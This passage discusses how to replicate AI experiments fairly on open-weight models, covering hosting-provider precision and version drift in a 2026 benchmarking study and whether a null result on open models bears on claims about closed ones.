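Companies usually don't publish the weights or sizes of the leading closed models. Researchers who use such a model through an interface can compare prompts and count correct answers, but they can't inject a concept into its activations, choose its numerical precision or plot its score against its size.

A closed model can also change without notice, so *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) used only open-weight models.

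Hung's study shows that publishing the weights isn't enough for a fair replication. It tested four open-weight models through hosting services instead of running fixed copies. Before Hung settled on a single provider for one model, some queries went through a different host, which served it at 8-bit precision. Hung queried Qwen3-235B through two endpoints and states that both served the same weights, but the second endpoint's name matches a July 2025 update with different post-training. The address used for Mistral's model ended in "latest", so it can lead to a different model later.

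A fair replication uses exactly the same files, precision and chat template for both conditions. Precision is a practical problem at this size, since the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up about 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each. A researcher who has to compress the model further should run the positive control on the compressed version, because a control that worked at full precision may fail after compression.

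People can reasonably disagree about whether a null result on open-weight models counts against a claim about closed ones, and no one seems to have published a general defence of either answer. FORRT describes two ways of judging changes in a replication that fit this disagreement. If the aim is to reproduce a phenomenon, any departure from the original may alter the result. On that view, a null result on Kimi has little bearing on a claim about Claude, whose training is different and partly secret. Usman and Williamson are similarly cautious, and state that their results don't cover proprietary frontier models.

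When a replication tests a theory, a change from the original study matters only if it affects something the theory depends on. A theory that an effect appears in any sufficiently large language model should apply to open and closed models alike. The best open models are also no longer far behind the best closed ones. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* places Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks. Similar scores don't prove that two models work alike inside, but they make it harder to dismiss a null result by saying that the open model isn't capable enough.

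The second view is more convincing when the original claim was about size. Someone who says that large models show an effect can't exclude every large model that outsiders can examine unless they name the other factor that is supposed to matter. If the claim was about one company's model, the first view is right, and a null result elsewhere shows only that the effect isn't general.

The dispute is easier to settle before the experiment, when the people who make the claim can name an open-weight model that should show the effect and state how large the effect should be. If they say no open model qualifies, only the company that owns the closed model can run the full test.
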